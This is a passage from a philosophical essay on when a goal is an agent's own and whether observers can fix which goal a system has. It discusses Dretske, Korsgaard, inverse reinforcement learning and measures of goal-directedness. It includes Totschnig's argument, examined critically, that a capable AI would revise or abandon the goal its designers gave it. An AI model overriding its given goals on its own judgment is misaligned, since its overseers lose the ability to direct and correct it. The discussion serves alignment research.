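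Castelfranchi lists several sources for goals that don't come from adoption or planning. Evolution may supply them, a designer may build in a fixed set of motives, or somebody may write goals into the system, leaving it no real choice. An agent can also learn new final goals, for instance when something it once wanted as a means becomes an end. The list is useful, but it doesn't show which of these sources makes a goal the agent's own.

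He also allows that agents occasionally adopt a goal altruistically, with no further advantage to themselves. Either these cases are exceptions to the rule, or the altruist already had a general goal of helping people and the rule still holds. The second answer makes the rule nearly empty, because you could credit anyone who adopts any goal with a prior wish to do that sort of thing.

The delivery robot hasn't adopted a goal, because its operator writes the address into it and it can't decline. A robot that already had the goal of staying dry could accept the customers' addresses and refuse the harbour. But it could equally well start with the goal of getting wet.

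### What the agent has learned

The philosopher Fred Dretske looked for the difference in the agent's history. In *Explaining Behavior* (1988), he uses a thermostat to distinguish two kinds of cause. The furnace comes on at a particular moment because the room has cooled, which bends a metal strip and closes a switch. Dretske calls the cooling a triggering cause. The bending of the strip turns on a furnace rather than, say, a lawn sprinkler because an engineer knew how the strip responds to temperature and wired it up accordingly. Dretske calls whatever set up the connection between strip and furnace a structuring cause.

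Dretske thinks that for a system to act for reasons of its own, its own learning must be the structuring cause of its behaviour. Suppose a rat presses a lever when a light is on, because pressing it then brings food. A state of the rat's brain indicates that the light is on. At first this state had no special connection with pressing. The food connected the two because the state indicated the light, and pressing brought food when the light was on. The rat's own past therefore explains why the state now moves its paw. Its goal is also part of the explanation, since Dretske treats wanting food as a condition in which getting food strengthens whatever behaviour produced it.

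Dretske's criterion draws the line in a different place from self-maintenance. *E. coli* inherits the machinery that steers it towards sugar. Natural selection explains why there are bacteria with this machinery, but no individual bacterium learned to use it, so the bacterium has no reasons of its own in Dretske's sense. The delivery robot that follows a typed address has none either, because programmers connected the address to the steering.

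Learning can produce strange goals, though. In 1954 the psychologists James Olds and Peter Milner reported that rats would press a lever hundreds of times an hour only to receive a small electric current in certain parts of their brains. The rats had learned to do this, so by Dretske's test they were pressing for reasons of their own, just as if they had been pressing for food. Likewise, a robot might learn by trial and error to head for the sea, if reaching water reinforced the behavior that had led it there.

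Learning has to start from something that already counts as a reward. Engineers made water a reward for the robot, and natural selection made food a reward for the rat. Dretske's test explains how a system acquires goals from that starting point. If the starting point has to be the system's own as well, neither the robot nor the rat qualifies.

In principle, lightning could assemble an exact duplicate of the trained rat, just as it could assemble a cell. The duplicate would press the lever when the light came on and eat the food, even though it had never learned to. A historical test also has the odd consequence that pressing for food would be the first rat's own goal but not the duplicate's, although nobody could tell the two apart by examining them.

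### Reconsidering a goal

A program can also learn about its own goals. *Software Agents with Concerns of Their Own* (Botelho, Nunes and colleagues, 2015) describes one that starts with no notion of goals. It records each state of its world and each action it takes, such as moving a block. From these records it infers which conditions it seems to be trying to bring about, what each action requires, and which conditions must come before others. It can then explain an action by what it contributed to the program's goal.

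Botelho and colleagues reply to the claim that only living things have motives of their own, because only they need to survive. They argue that a simple organism such as a bacterium also just follows rules, with natural forces in place of program instructions. This reply works well against someone who thinks that mechanical systems can't have motives, but poorly against Barandiaran and colleagues, who agree that the bacterium is a mechanism and care about what the mechanism keeps going.

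The program's view of itself could also be mistaken, just as a man may sincerely believe that he works late for his family when he is really avoiding them. Botelho and colleagues count a goal as the system's whether it really determines the system's behaviour or is just how the system understands itself. That makes it an ascribed goal, and the system is the observer that ascribes it.

Still, an agent that recognizes a goal might go on to ask whether to keep it. Totschnig thinks this is what autonomy should mean. He follows Kant, who described autonomy as giving oneself the law, and reserves "full autonomy" for the capacity to decide for oneself what one's goal will be. (Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues (2025), in *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous*, also treat the ability to develop its own objectives as the mark of a fully autonomous AI, and argue against allowing it.)

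The usual argument against this possibility, which also underlies Häggström's paperclip maker, is that giving up a final goal hardly ever serves that goal. Totschnig calls this the finality argument and gives a second version, in which only a higher goal could justify changing a goal, and a final goal by definition has none above it. He admits that existing machines seem to support the argument. Somebody could program a self-driving car to knock over stop signs or burn fuel as fast as possible, and nothing the car learned about traffic would change that goal.

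He replies that the argument wrongly separates what an agent wants from what it believes. An agent has to understand its goal in terms of what it knows about the world. He uses the philosopher Steve Petersen's example of a machine that has turned all the paper, and everyone who might have used it, into paperclip-shaped objects. It is unclear whether those objects are still paperclips, and a machine that decides they aren't will stop well short of converting the universe.

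Totschnig argues that more precise instructions don't remove the problem. You could define the object by its alloy and its length in metres, but the definition of a metre refers to light, a vacuum and the second, which belong to scientific theories that might turn out to be wrong. If someone in the eighteenth century had left you instructions to collect phlogiston, a substance that chemists then believed escaped from burning things, you would have to choose between following the instructions as he understood them, which would be impossible, and working out what he would have wanted if he had known modern chemistry.

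This shows that a learning machine might do something its designers never expected, but it is a stretch to call that choosing a goal. A builder who finds the plans ambiguous about a wall and settles the matter himself hasn't chosen to build the house. Totschnig says that "for all practical purposes" the machine would be determining its own goal, and that may be true for somebody trying to control it. But the difference matters for ownership, because the machine is still trying to carry out an instruction.

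Totschnig relies more on a second argument, which he calls incontrovertible. He argues that a machine with a general understanding of the world would understand what goals are, and so would know that a goal matters only if it serves some value. It would therefore adopt only goals that seemed valid to it, given the values it recognized. Totschnig leaves open what those values would be, since philosophers disagree about whether values come from the world, reason, evolution or the will. He expects the machine to change its original goal whichever of these views is right.

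The weak point in Totschnig's argument is the step from understanding that a goal lacks justification to no longer pursuing it. A compulsive gambler can know that nothing justifies another night at the casino and go anyway. Hume would say that such a judgement alone never moves anyone to act. Totschnig could answer that the gambler is irrational and that the machine he describes wouldn't be, but then he needs a notion of rationality that goes beyond finding good means to a goal, which his opponents refuse to grant. He has shown that a machine that cares whether its goals are valid could revise them, but whether it cares depends on how it came to be.

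The capacity to reconsider a goal is still an attractive test of whether the goal is the agent's own. The test needn't require that the agent has actually reconsidered. Most parents have never reconsidered their wish for their children to do well, and the wish is still their own. The delivery robot fails the test because it can't question its goal. If a more capable robot could question whether to go to the bottom of the harbour and still wanted to go, its goal would pass.

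### Limits from the nature of action

A single robot could meet all of these conditions. It might run without an operator, have a motivation to be near deep water, have learned through its own successes and failures to head for the sea, and still consider the sea bed the best place to be after thinking it over. Franklin and Graesser, Luck and d'Inverno, Dretske and Totschnig would all have grounds for calling this goal the robot's own, even if the robot destroys itself by driving off a pier to reach it. Their tests concern how an agent comes by a goal or holds on to it, and do not restrict what the goal can be.

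The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe thought that some goals make no sense as things to want. In *Intention* (1957), she suggests that anyone who believes a person can want anything at all should go up to somebody and say "I want a saucer of mud." The listener would naturally ask what for. If the speaker insists that he doesn't want it for anything, and that nothing about having it appeals to him, it becomes unclear what he means by "want". He has to be able to say what he sees as good about it.

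Anscombe's requirement still allows a person to want any object, as long as he sees something good in it. The wish for mud makes sense if he says that he likes the smell or that cool mud soothes his hands, even if the mud isn't really good for him. Her requirement is also about creatures that can answer when somebody asks them why. She accepts that the basic sign of wanting something is trying to get it, and an animal or the robot on its way to the harbour can do that without explaining itself.

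In *Self-Constitution* (2009), Christine Korsgaard argues that action has a built-in aim. A house with a leaking roof is defective by a standard set by what houses are for. Similarly, she thinks the function of action is to unify the agent, so that what happens is something the agent does and not just something one of its impulses causes.

A man who obeys each impulse as it arises isn't the author of what he does, because nothing distinguishes him from the impulses. To be the author, he has to act on a principle, which means treating his reason as one that would also apply on other occasions. Korsgaard argues that this eventually commits him to Kant's moral law, that you should act only on principles you could will everyone to follow. Kant's example is borrowing money with a promise to repay it that you know you can't keep. If everyone did this, nobody would believe such promises, so you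 can't will the principle for everyone and still expect it to get you the money.

If Korsgaard is right, some goals conflict with agency itself because of what they are, but these aren't the goals that threaten survival. Driving into an empty harbour threatens the driver's survival but deceives nobody, and it isn't obvious that her principle forbids it. A swindler's goals are forbidden, though they may keep him very comfortable. Korsgaard has to allow that swindlers act, since otherwise nobody could blame them, so she describes bad actions as defective ones. An agent can therefore have a forbidden goal, but it does badly as an agent when it pursues that goal.

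David Enoch's *Agency, Shmagency* (2006) argues that the nature of agency gives us a standard only if we already have a reason to be agents. Suppose that nothing counts as an action unless it aims at self-constitution. Someone could reply that he is happy to be a "shmagent", who does things very much like actions but without that aim. Similarly, the rules of chess make checkmate the aim of the game, but a child who moves the pieces around to make patterns isn't making a mistake unless she has some reason to play chess.

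Luca Ferrero replied in *Constitutivism and the Inescapability of Agency* (2009) that no one can question agency from outside it. You can leave a chess game and ask whether it is worth playing, but anyone who asks whether to be an agent is already weighing reasons and making up his mind, which is what agents do. Enoch has answered that being unable to leave a game doesn't give you a reason to care about winning it. A prisoner whose guards make him play chess every day might still see no reason to try to win.

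Ferrero's reply is strongest against a person who asks whether to be an agent, since he can't ask this without deliberating. It is much weaker when the question is what kinds of system could exist. An engineer can build a shmagent and remain an agent, and the machine may never ask whether it should be an agent. If it plans a route to the bottom of the harbour, avoids the traffic and gets there, Korsgaard can deny that it is an agent or call it a defective one, but it has still pursued the goal competently. Her argument therefore limits what we should call an agent, and perhaps what agents should do, more than it limits which goals a system can have.

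## Whether there is a fact about which goal a system has

Asking whether a goal is a system's own assumes that the system has a particular goal. But an observer can describe almost any behaviour as the pursuit of almost any goal, including opposite ones. If nothing settles which description is right, "the system's own goal" may not refer to anything, and strong definitions of agency would then demand something that no system has.

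The most precise results on this question come from inverse reinforcement learning, the search for a reward function that would explain a system's behaviour. Stuart Russell discussed the problem in 1998, and he and Andrew Ng published algorithms for it in 2000.

### Goals that fit any behaviour

Ng and Russell noticed that a reward of zero is consistent with everything. If R(s, a) = 0 for every state s and action a, the value of any policy π is

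V(π) = 0 + γ × 0 + γ² × 0 + ... = 0

No policy does better than any other, so all of them are optimal. That includes the policies of a thermostat that heats a cold room, one that never turns the heating on, and one that switches it on and off at random.

Even if we rule out zero reward because it is hardly a goal, every deterministic policy is still optimal for some reward function, such as one that gives 1 for each action the policy prescribes and 0 for every other action. For the thermostat, this is the goal of turning the heating on below 20 degrees and off above 20, whatever happens to the room.

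Some of the ambiguity in inverse reinforcement learning is harmless. For example, doubling every reward doesn't change the best behaviour. More observation can reduce other ambiguity. If a robot in a corridor steps right, you can find out whether its goal is the charger or the far end by moving the charger and seeing where the robot goes.

It is hard to find out whether a thermostat wants a room at 20 degrees or only wants to follow its switching rule. If you connected it to an air conditioner instead of a heater, it would make a cold room colder. This might show that it only wants to follow its rule. But it could also want 20 degrees and either believe that it is still connected to a heater or be bad at choosing actions. Moving a system to new surroundings reveals its goal only if you already know what it believes and how well it plans.

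### A goal and a way of planning

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, turn this into a theorem. They divide a system into a reward function R and a planner p, which is whatever turns the reward function into behaviour. A planner may be perfect, biased or hopeless. The pair fits the system's policy π if

p(R) = π

Even if an observer already knows a system's whole policy, π, so that watching the system for longer can't help, every reward function fits that policy. A planner is a rule that turns a reward function into a policy, and you can pair any reward function with a planner that produces π whatever the reward is.

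Here are four accounts of an ordinary thermostat, all of which predict the same behaviour:

- It wants the room at 20 degrees and picks the best action.
- It wants the room as far from 20 degrees as possible and picks the worst action.
- It wants to follow its switching rule and picks whatever action earns the most reward immediately.
- It wants nothing and follows its switching rule anyway.

The account in which the thermostat wants the wrong temperature and plans badly is an example of a general trick. For any planner p, define an opposite planner −p that treats each reward function as p would treat its negative, so that −p(R) = p(−R). Then

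−p(−R) = p(R) = π

Reversing both the goal and the planning leaves the behaviour unchanged.

The perverse thermostat sounds like a needlessly complicated story, so the obvious response is to prefer the simplest account. Armstrong and Mindermann show that this doesn't work in general. They measure the complexity K of an account by the length of the shortest program that produces it. Suppose you have any pair (p, R) that fits the behaviour. A short program can apply p to R to get the policy π, and a few more lines can turn π into the account on which the system wants nothing and follows π anyway. Writing p_π for the planner that always produces π, we have

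K(p_π, 0) ≤ K(p, R) + c

where c is the length of the extra lines. This holds even if (p, R) is the simplest pair that fits, so the empty account is always close to the simplest. The reversed account costs little more than the original too, because it adds only two minus signs.

The proof depends on the programming language. Somebody could design a language in which the correct account of a person is the single symbol "0" and every other account takes a million pages. Armstrong and Mindermann rule this out by assuming a "reasonable" language, in which simple operations such as reversing a sign have short programs. They admit that nobody has settled what makes a language reasonable.

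They also argue that a sensible account of a person is more complex than the empty one, because it has to specify exactly where she goes wrong. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much those people would pay for goods. A full account would have to include how strong this effect is for each person and why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. This part of the argument is informal, and they label it a conjecture.

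The argument about the empty account is weak for a thermostat, whose behaviour takes so few lines to describe that c may be as long as the whole description. Being within c of the simplest account therefore means very little. The reversed account is still a problem, since "pick the best" and "pick the worst" are about equally short.

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that anyone inferring a goal needs "normative assumptions" about the goal or the planner that behaviour can't supply. They point out that people constantly judge what others want and often agree, so people must share some such assumptions. Without these assumptions, a machine that tries to serve somebody by watching her can go badly wrong, because whatever policy it chooses, she might have a reward function for which that policy falls short by at least half as much as the worst possible policy could.

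There may still be a fact about what she wants. Armstrong and Mindermann write as if the person has a true reward function that the observer can't identify. The fact might depend on something other than behaviour, such as how the system works inside. If you open a computerized thermostat and find that it predicts the room's temperature after each action and scores the result, you can rule out that it only follows a switching rule. An old thermostat with a bent metal strip contains no such prediction, and you can't learn by opening it whether it wants warmth or only wants to switch.

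Even with the computerized thermostat, somebody could say that the scores measure how much it hates each temperature and that it always picks the one it hates most. With a person, you could check whether she is pleased or upset when she gets what she supposedly hates. The thermostat has no such reaction, so the only reason to say that it wants 20 degrees is that it brings the room to 20 degrees. Most people would accept that reason, but it relies on the assumption that a system wants what it brings about, which is one of the assumptions Armstrong and Mindermann had in mind.

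### Predicting with goals

The philosopher Daniel Dennett based his theory of the mind on an assumption of this sort. He distinguished three ways of predicting what something will do. From the physical stance, you use the laws of physics and what the thing is made of. From the design stance, you assume it will work as designed. From the intentional stance, you treat it as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want, and predict that it will act accordingly. On his account, you are justified in ascribing goals when doing so helps you predict, which is close to McCarthy's test of usefulness.

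Assuming that the system is rational rules out the reversed thermostat, since a rational system doesn't pick the worst action. But real agents aren't fully rational. A beginner who keeps losing his queen at chess would count as wanting to lose it, unless you allow for mistakes, and then you have to decide which moves are mistakes.

Dennett still thought goals were real. In *Real Patterns* (1991), he argued that the patterns we see from the intentional stance are really there, because someone who ignored them would miss a good way of predicting behaviour. But he also accepted that two people might ascribe quite different beliefs to the same person and predict that person's behaviour equally well, with no deeper fact about who was right.

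Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turn the choice between stances into a calculation. They call a system a device if an observer describes it by how it responds to inputs, and an agent if the observer describes it by what it is trying to achieve. A falling stone is easier to treat as a device, since saying that it "wants" to reach the ground doesn't explain why its path is a parabola. The network that chooses moves in AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, is easier to treat as an agent. It may only react to the board position, but describing its reactions would take an enormous number of apparently arbitrary weights, whereas "it wants to win" is short. The thermostat is on a "knife edge" between the two, because "turn on the heat when it's cold" and "keep the room near 20" are about equally simple.

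If the observer starts with no preference between the two hypotheses, Bayes' rule gives

P(agent | behaviour) = P(behaviour | agent) / [P(behaviour | agent) + P(behaviour | device)]

Orseau and colleagues tried this on a triangle that moves around a grid containing walls and four coloured balloons. The triangle can be described as a device that responds only to its last move and what is in front of it, or as an agent that heads for one of the balloons, with some probability of error at each step.

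When the triangle went straight to a balloon, the negative logarithm of the probability of its path was 18.16 on the device hypothesis and 11.31 on the agent hypothesis. A lower number means a better prediction, and the difference of 6.85 corresponds to odds of about 940 to 1 in favour of an agent. In another run, the triangle took 66 steps to reach a balloon when 36 would have been enough. It was still classified as an agent, because the balloon was hard to reach and a device would seldom have got there. A triangle that ran in circles and one that turned whenever it met a wall were both classified as devices, although you could easily say of the second that "it wants to avoid walls".

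One run shows how much the conclusion depends on the observer's assumptions. The triangle set off towards one balloon, then changed course and went to another. From the same movement, an observer who assumed that agents never change their goals would have concluded that the triangle was a device, while one who allowed for occasional changes would have found overwhelming odds that it was an agent.

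The list of possible goals also matters. Orseau and colleagues considered only the four balloons as goals, so their method could not classify a triangle whose goal was to run in circles as an agent. If you include every conceivable goal, you have to give the complicated ones less weight, or every movement will fit some goal perfectly. They suggest weighting goals and devices by the length of their descriptions, but you can describe any agent as a device by adding a general planning program of fixed length. With enough evidence about a complicated system, the difference between the agent and device hypotheses stays within that fixed amount. They propose taking computing time into account as well, which makes the distinction depend partly on how much computation the observer can do.

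### Beliefs and goals that fit together

Biehl's thesis, *Formal approaches to a definition of agents* (2017), left goal-directedness without a formal definition. Biehl and Virgo (2022) take up the question in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, where they ask whether an interpretation is consistent with a system's inner workings, rather than how well it predicts. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a decision problem in which the agent can't see the true state of things and has to act on its beliefs about it.

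Their test works as follows. Take a machine with an internal state m, and let an observer ascribe to each state a belief ψ(m), which assigns probabilities to the hidden facts about the world. When the machine receives an input and moves to a new state m′, the belief ψ(m′) must be what Bayes' rule gives if you start from ψ(m) and learn that input. The machine's output must also be the best action given its belief:

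ω(m) = π*(ψ(m))

Here ω(m) is the machine's output in state m, and π* is the best policy for the goal that the observer has ascribed.

For example, suppose a thermostat has two internal states, COLD and WARM, which record only its latest reading. You could interpret it as believing that the room's temperature never changes and that its sensor is right 90% of the time, with COLD meaning that it is 90% sure the room is cold. By Bayes' rule, another cold reading should then raise the odds from 9:1 to 81:1, or a probability of about 98.8%. But the thermostat stays in COLD, which is supposed to mean 90%, so this interpretation fails. You could instead interpret it as believing that the room's temperature can change and that its sensor is never wrong. COLD would then mean that it is certain the room is cold, and a second cold reading would not change this belief.

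So even a thermostat limits what an observer can consistently ascribe to it, though it limits the goal much less. An observer can still consistently ascribe a goal that gives every outcome zero reward, because every action is then equally good.

Biehl and Virgo require the beliefs ascribed to a system to be consistent with one another, but not to be true, since an agent can reason well from false beliefs. A delivery robot that drives off the pier could therefore be trying to reach the water, or a customer whose door it believes is at the end of the pier. Both interpretations may be consistent. Biehl and Virgo accept that a system can have several interpretations, and they define an agent as a system together with one of them. On this definition, the same robot is part of two agents, one that wants to reach the customer and one that wants to reach the water.

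In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) work out how many such interpretations there are. They combine the beliefs and goal into one imagined environment, which includes a success signal that the system can't see. An interpretation is permissible if the system's behaviour gives the system the best possible chance of succeeding at least once in that environment.

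They prove that every system has a permissible interpretation, though it may be trivial, such as one in which success is certain whatever the system does, so all behaviour is equally good. They also prove that if a system's behaviour involves no chance, you can imagine an environment in which that behaviour is better than any other, because a single departure from it would destroy all hope of success. A thermostat, for example, behaves just as it would if it believed that breaking its switching rule even once would bring disaster. Random behaviour can't be uniquely best, because whenever it is best, the deterministic behaviours it mixes would each do just as well.

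McGregor and colleagues call this "in a sense a 'no-go theorem'" for anyone hoping to recognize agents by some special feature of their behaviour. The theorem is a problem for Orseau and colleagues' method but does not defeat it. A goal that spells out everything a system does is as long as the behaviour itself, so an observer who penalizes long descriptions will rarely choose it. The method must therefore rely mostly on this penalty to exclude such goals. McGregor and colleagues suspect that nobody will find the disaster-fearing thermostat a useful idea, but they do not yet have a way to rank the permissible interpretations.

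McGregor and colleagues also found that goals can affect which beliefs an observer may ascribe to a system. Suppose you need a message to reach a friend at least once. You have already posted one copy, and there is a 90% chance that it arrived. You can now send one more, either to her old address, which is right only if the first copy arrived, or to her new address, which is right only if it didn't. You should choose the new address, because if the first copy arrived, it doesn't matter where you send the second. Somebody who watched only this choice might conclude that you think the first copy was lost, when you are 90% sure that it arrived. McGregor and colleagues prove that an observer can always update a system's ascribed beliefs as if it had not yet succeeded. The observer can also avoid this strange rule by ascribing a slightly different goal, in which only the first success counts,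 and the system's behaviour is the same under both goals.

### Measuring how far a mouse wants cheese

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, propose a measure of how strongly a system's behaviour points towards a given goal, which they want to use to check AI systems. The measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), is based on how much better you can predict a system by assuming that it has the goal than by guessing at random.

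For each level of success that a system could achieve, they take the policy that achieves it while otherwise being as random as possible. Call such a policy m. The measure is

MEG_U(π) = max over m of E_π [ Σ_D ( log m(D | Pa_D) − log (1 / |dom(D)|) ) ]

Here π is the system's actual policy and U is a utility function that expresses the goal. D stands for each decision the system makes, Pa_D is the information it has when making it, and |dom(D)| is the number of options. E_π is the average over what the system does. The first logarithm measures how well m predicts the decision, and the second measures how well a random guess does.

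Their example is a mouse in the middle of a small grid, with cheese on the left or on the right. The mouse can see the cheese and goes towards it 80% of the time. The model that predicts this best also gives the cheese a probability of 0.8. Using logarithms to base 2, its average score is

0.8 log₂ 0.8 + 0.2 log₂ 0.2 ≈ −0.258 − 0.464 = −0.722

A random guess between two options scores log₂ ½ = −1, so

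MEG ≈ −0.722 − (−1) = 0.278

or about 0.28 bits. (MacDermott and colleagues use natural logarithms and get 0.19, which is the same amount in different units.) A more optimistic model does worse. If you predict that the mouse will go for the cheese 90% of the time, the result is only about 0.21 bits. A mouse that always goes for the cheese scores 1 bit, and one that goes either way equally often scores 0.

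If the reward is always zero, every policy is equally successful, and the most random one is a coin toss. The best model then predicts the mouse's behavior no better than guessing, so the measure gives a score of 0 whatever the mouse does.

The measure doesn't distinguish pursuing a goal from avoiding it. A mouse that goes towards the cheese only 20% of the time also scores 0.28 bits, because the models include ones that do worse than chance. MacDermott and colleagues note that you could give such a mouse a negative score instead. That would be sensible, but it assumes that a system wants what it tends to bring about.

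If the utility function can refer to the system's own actions, it can reward the system for doing whatever its policy prescribes, and every deterministic policy then gets the highest possible score. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by having the observer choose which variables the goal may be about, which can include where the cheese ends up but not the system's actions. The score depends heavily on this choice. If the mouse is following a smell that the observer didn't think to include, its score will be too low. MacDermott and colleagues therefore treat the score as evidence, and say that a lack of evidence for a goal doesn't prove there is none.

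### A maze without cheese

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. They make some of their objections to MacDermott and colleagues by slightly changing the mouse's grid.

If the cheese is removed, every route is equally good at reaching it. A mouse that wanders at random does as well as possible, so it seems to be pursuing the cheese perfectly. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that the definition lets every agent have any goal it can't affect.

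MacDermott and colleagues have a theorem about this. If none of a system's decisions can influence a utility function, its score for that utility function is 0. All policies then achieve the same expected utility, so the only model in the set is the random one, and

log (1 / |dom(D)|) − log (1 / |dom(D)|) = 0

for every decision. The mouse in the empty grid gets no credit for pursuing cheese, and the definition isn't too permissive after all.

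Rajcic and Søgaard reply that 0 is also the highest score any behaviour could get in that grid. They are right that the score doesn't show that the mouse has no interest in cheese. A man searching his flat for keys he left at the office wants to find them, but he can't succeed there. If the only outcome you measure is whether he finds the keys, he scores 0, just like someone pacing about for exercise. The theorem helps you avoid ascribing a goal too easily, but it doesn't help you find a goal that circumstances have made unreachable. To find the man's goal, you have to know what he would do if the keys were there. MacDermott and colleagues mention testing systems under changed conditions as future work.

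In another version, a black hole replaces the cheese, and the mouse falls into it whichever way it goes. The mouse's movements seem to affect something in this case, so Rajcic and Søgaard think it is unclear whether the theorem applies. If utility depends only on where the mouse ends up, the proof still works, because every policy has the same result and the score is again 0. If utility also depends on how soon the mouse gets there, and the left-hand route is shorter, a mouse that always goes left can score above 0. Whether the theorem applies therefore depends on what the observer counts as the outcome, which is roughly what Rajcic and Søgaard say.

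Their objection about granularity is harder to answer. Does the mouse want this piece of cheese, or any cheese, or just to stop being hungry? Would it go for the cheese if it couldn't eat it until tomorrow? You can test some of these possibilities by swapping the cheddar for cream cheese, but you can always add a detail to the description of the goal that the mouse's behaviour so far doesn't settle.

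An experiment by MacDermott and colleagues shows that an agent's behaviour can fit another goal better than the one it actually has. They put an agent in a grid with a cliff along the top edge and a goal area in the corner, and computed the best policy for goal areas of one to four squares. With one square, the policy scored 37.8 for the reward it was built to maximize. With four squares, it scored 18.9, because reaching a larger area is easier and so gives less evidence of trying. But when they searched for the utility function that best predicted the four-square policy, the score was about 35. The agent always went to the nearest part of the area, so its behaviour fitted a narrower goal better.

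This kind of uncertainty is less serious than the kind Armstrong and Mindermann describe. Someone who wants a sandwich may have no view about whether it should be cut in half, but that doesn't mean she might want to avoid sandwiches. A goal can be definite enough to rule out most alternatives and still leave some details open.

Rajcic and Søgaard also doubt that looking inside a system will help. A mouse might search for something yellow without knowing that it is cheese, so part of what makes its goal cheese lies outside the mouse. They also trained up to 1,000 small neural networks, each on one of two tasks, and then trained another program to tell from the networks' raw weights which task each had learned. It did no better than chance. They take this to show that different networks can carry out the same goal in so many ways that no common trace remains. That is a strong conclusion to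 draw from simple classifiers and one way of reading their weights, and Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge that their choice of program for reading the weights might explain the result.

A further problem arises when several agents respond to one another. If one mouse sees another walking away from the smell of cheese, it has to work out whether the other mouse is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. The other mouse may be wondering the same about the first. Methods for modelling such cases exist, but the calculations quickly become too large to carry out.

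Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that these measures describe the fit between a system and a model that somebody has chosen. That seems right, but the fit isn't a matter of opinion. If a mouse goes for the cheese 80% of the time, anyone who chooses to measure whether it gets the cheese will calculate the same score, 0.28 bits.

### Choosing a frame

In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) extend this point from goals to agency as a whole. They argue that it makes no sense to ask whether a system is an agent without choosing a "reference frame", a set of commitments about how to apply the definition of agency. This is roughly like the way speed depends on what it is measured against. A passenger asleep on a train is still relative to her seat but moving relative to the track.

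They divide the conditions that Barandiaran and colleagues set out in 2009 into four and argue that each depends on a choice.

You can draw the boundary of an agent in more than one place. The physicist Niels Bohr gave the example of a person holding a stick, which you might count as part of the person or part of the surroundings. You could draw the line around a thermostat alone or include the furnace. With a learning program, you could include the whole neural network or only its last few layers, and moving the boundary can change which policy is best.

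To decide whether a system is the source of its own actions, you have to choose which causes to consider. Abel and colleagues cite work on a method for finding agents in causal models, where adding or removing variables from the model can change whether the method finds an agent.

Whether a system adapts depends on what you count as a change in its behaviour. A thermostat adapts in the sense that it does different things in a cold room and a warm one, but it always follows the same rule, so in another sense it never changes.

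Abel and colleagues rely on the result about zero reward for their argument about goals. They add that you could credit a rock with the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. To dismiss this as meaningless, you need a principle, such as preferring simple goals or useful explanations, and they think the choice of principle is arbitrary.

They describe their argument as purely philosophical and haven't yet defined a frame mathematically or proved the general claim. The word "arbitrary" is also stronger than their examples support. You have to choose what to measure a passenger's speed against, but if you want to work out when she will reach the next station, you need her speed relative to the track, not her seat.

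Barandiaran and colleagues required a system's norm to come from the conditions for its own continued existence. Abel and colleagues leave this requirement out of their version of the condition, so their argument about rocks and zero reward doesn't address it. If a cell's need to maintain itself determines its goal, an observer wouldn't need to bring in an outside principle.

### Whether survival settles the question

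Survival does seem to determine which of two opposite goals a system has. Feeding helps to explain why a bacterium is still there to feed. Nothing similar is true of starving, even though an observer could describe the bacterium as trying to starve and repeatedly failing. This loop of cause and effect between feeding and survival, which a thermostat lacks, exists whether or not anyone finds it useful to describe.

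The conditions for survival don't depend on the observer. In Barandiaran and Egbert's model, a cell whose metabolism is too small for a steady food supply dies, and nobody can change this by ascribing a different goal to it. You still have to assume that continuing to exist is the standard by which the cell succeeds or fails, but the same assumption covers all living things.

Even so, you have to say which system you mean. A honeybee usually dies when it stings a mammal, but the sting may protect the colony. It is a failure if the system is the bee, and may be a success if the system is the colony. Both maintain themselves, so you can't use survival to choose between them.

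A defender of the view can answer that there are two systems here, each with its own norm. A soldier's death can be bad for him and good for his army, and there is still a fact about what is good for each. This is a fair answer, and Abel and colleagues concede that choosing a boundary might look like choosing which system to talk about. The answer works less well when the boundaries of a single system are unclear. When a bacterium divides in two, it is unclear whether it has survived twice or not at all. A standard based on its continued existence needs an answer, which the chemistry of cell division doesn't provide.

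The choice of timescale causes more trouble. Suppose a starving cell can reach a small patch of food that will keep it alive for an hour. It could instead head for a large patch that would feed it for a week, but it has only a 70% chance of getting there, and if it fails it dies within minutes. It can't do both. Its chances of being alive are then:

| Time from now | Small patch | Large patch |
|---|---|---|
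| Half an hour | 100% | 70% |
| One day | 0% | 70% |

The cell has to go to the small patch to survive for half an hour, but to the large one to survive for a day. Kolchinsky and Wolpert's measure of the information that matters for survival also depends on the timescale, since it compares outcomes at a later time τ that somebody has to choose.

Looking at the very long run does not settle which policy is best, because the cell's chance of being alive is eventually zero whatever it does. All its policies are then equally good, as they are under a reward of zero. Barandiaran and Egbert get a definite answer from their model by asking what would happen if the food supply stayed the same for ever, though no real food supply does. Adding up the cell's expected hours of life favours the large patch and avoids choosing a single moment, but counting an hour next week as much as the coming hour is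 also a choice.

So judging viability requires choosing a boundary and a timescale, and Abel and colleagues are right to that extent. But for a bacterium, the choice often makes little difference. Swimming away from poison usually helps it survive, whether you consider the next ten minutes or the next day, and whether or not you count the fluid just outside its membrane as part of it. The choice matters in special cases, such as division or a gamble between two patches of food.

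The choices of boundary and timescale matter much more for a delivery robot. On its own, the robot doesn't maintain itself, so viability gives it no goal. But if you draw the boundary round the whole delivery company, including its staff, workshop and other robots, delivering food helps to keep the system going, because customers pay for deliveries and the company spends the money on wages and repairs. Driving into the harbour is then a failure by the company's standard, though the robot's behaviour is the same whichever boundary you draw. With a thermostat, you can fix both the boundary and the timescale and still have to decide whether its goal is to keep the room warm or just to follow its switching rule.

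## Whether an agent's own goals must serve its survival

Suppose an organism's need to keep itself going does set a standard for its behaviour, once somebody has fixed the boundary and the timescale. Many organisms still do things that kill them, and some of this behaviour looks goal-directed. If it is, an agent's own goals don't always serve its survival.

### Deaths that serve somebody else

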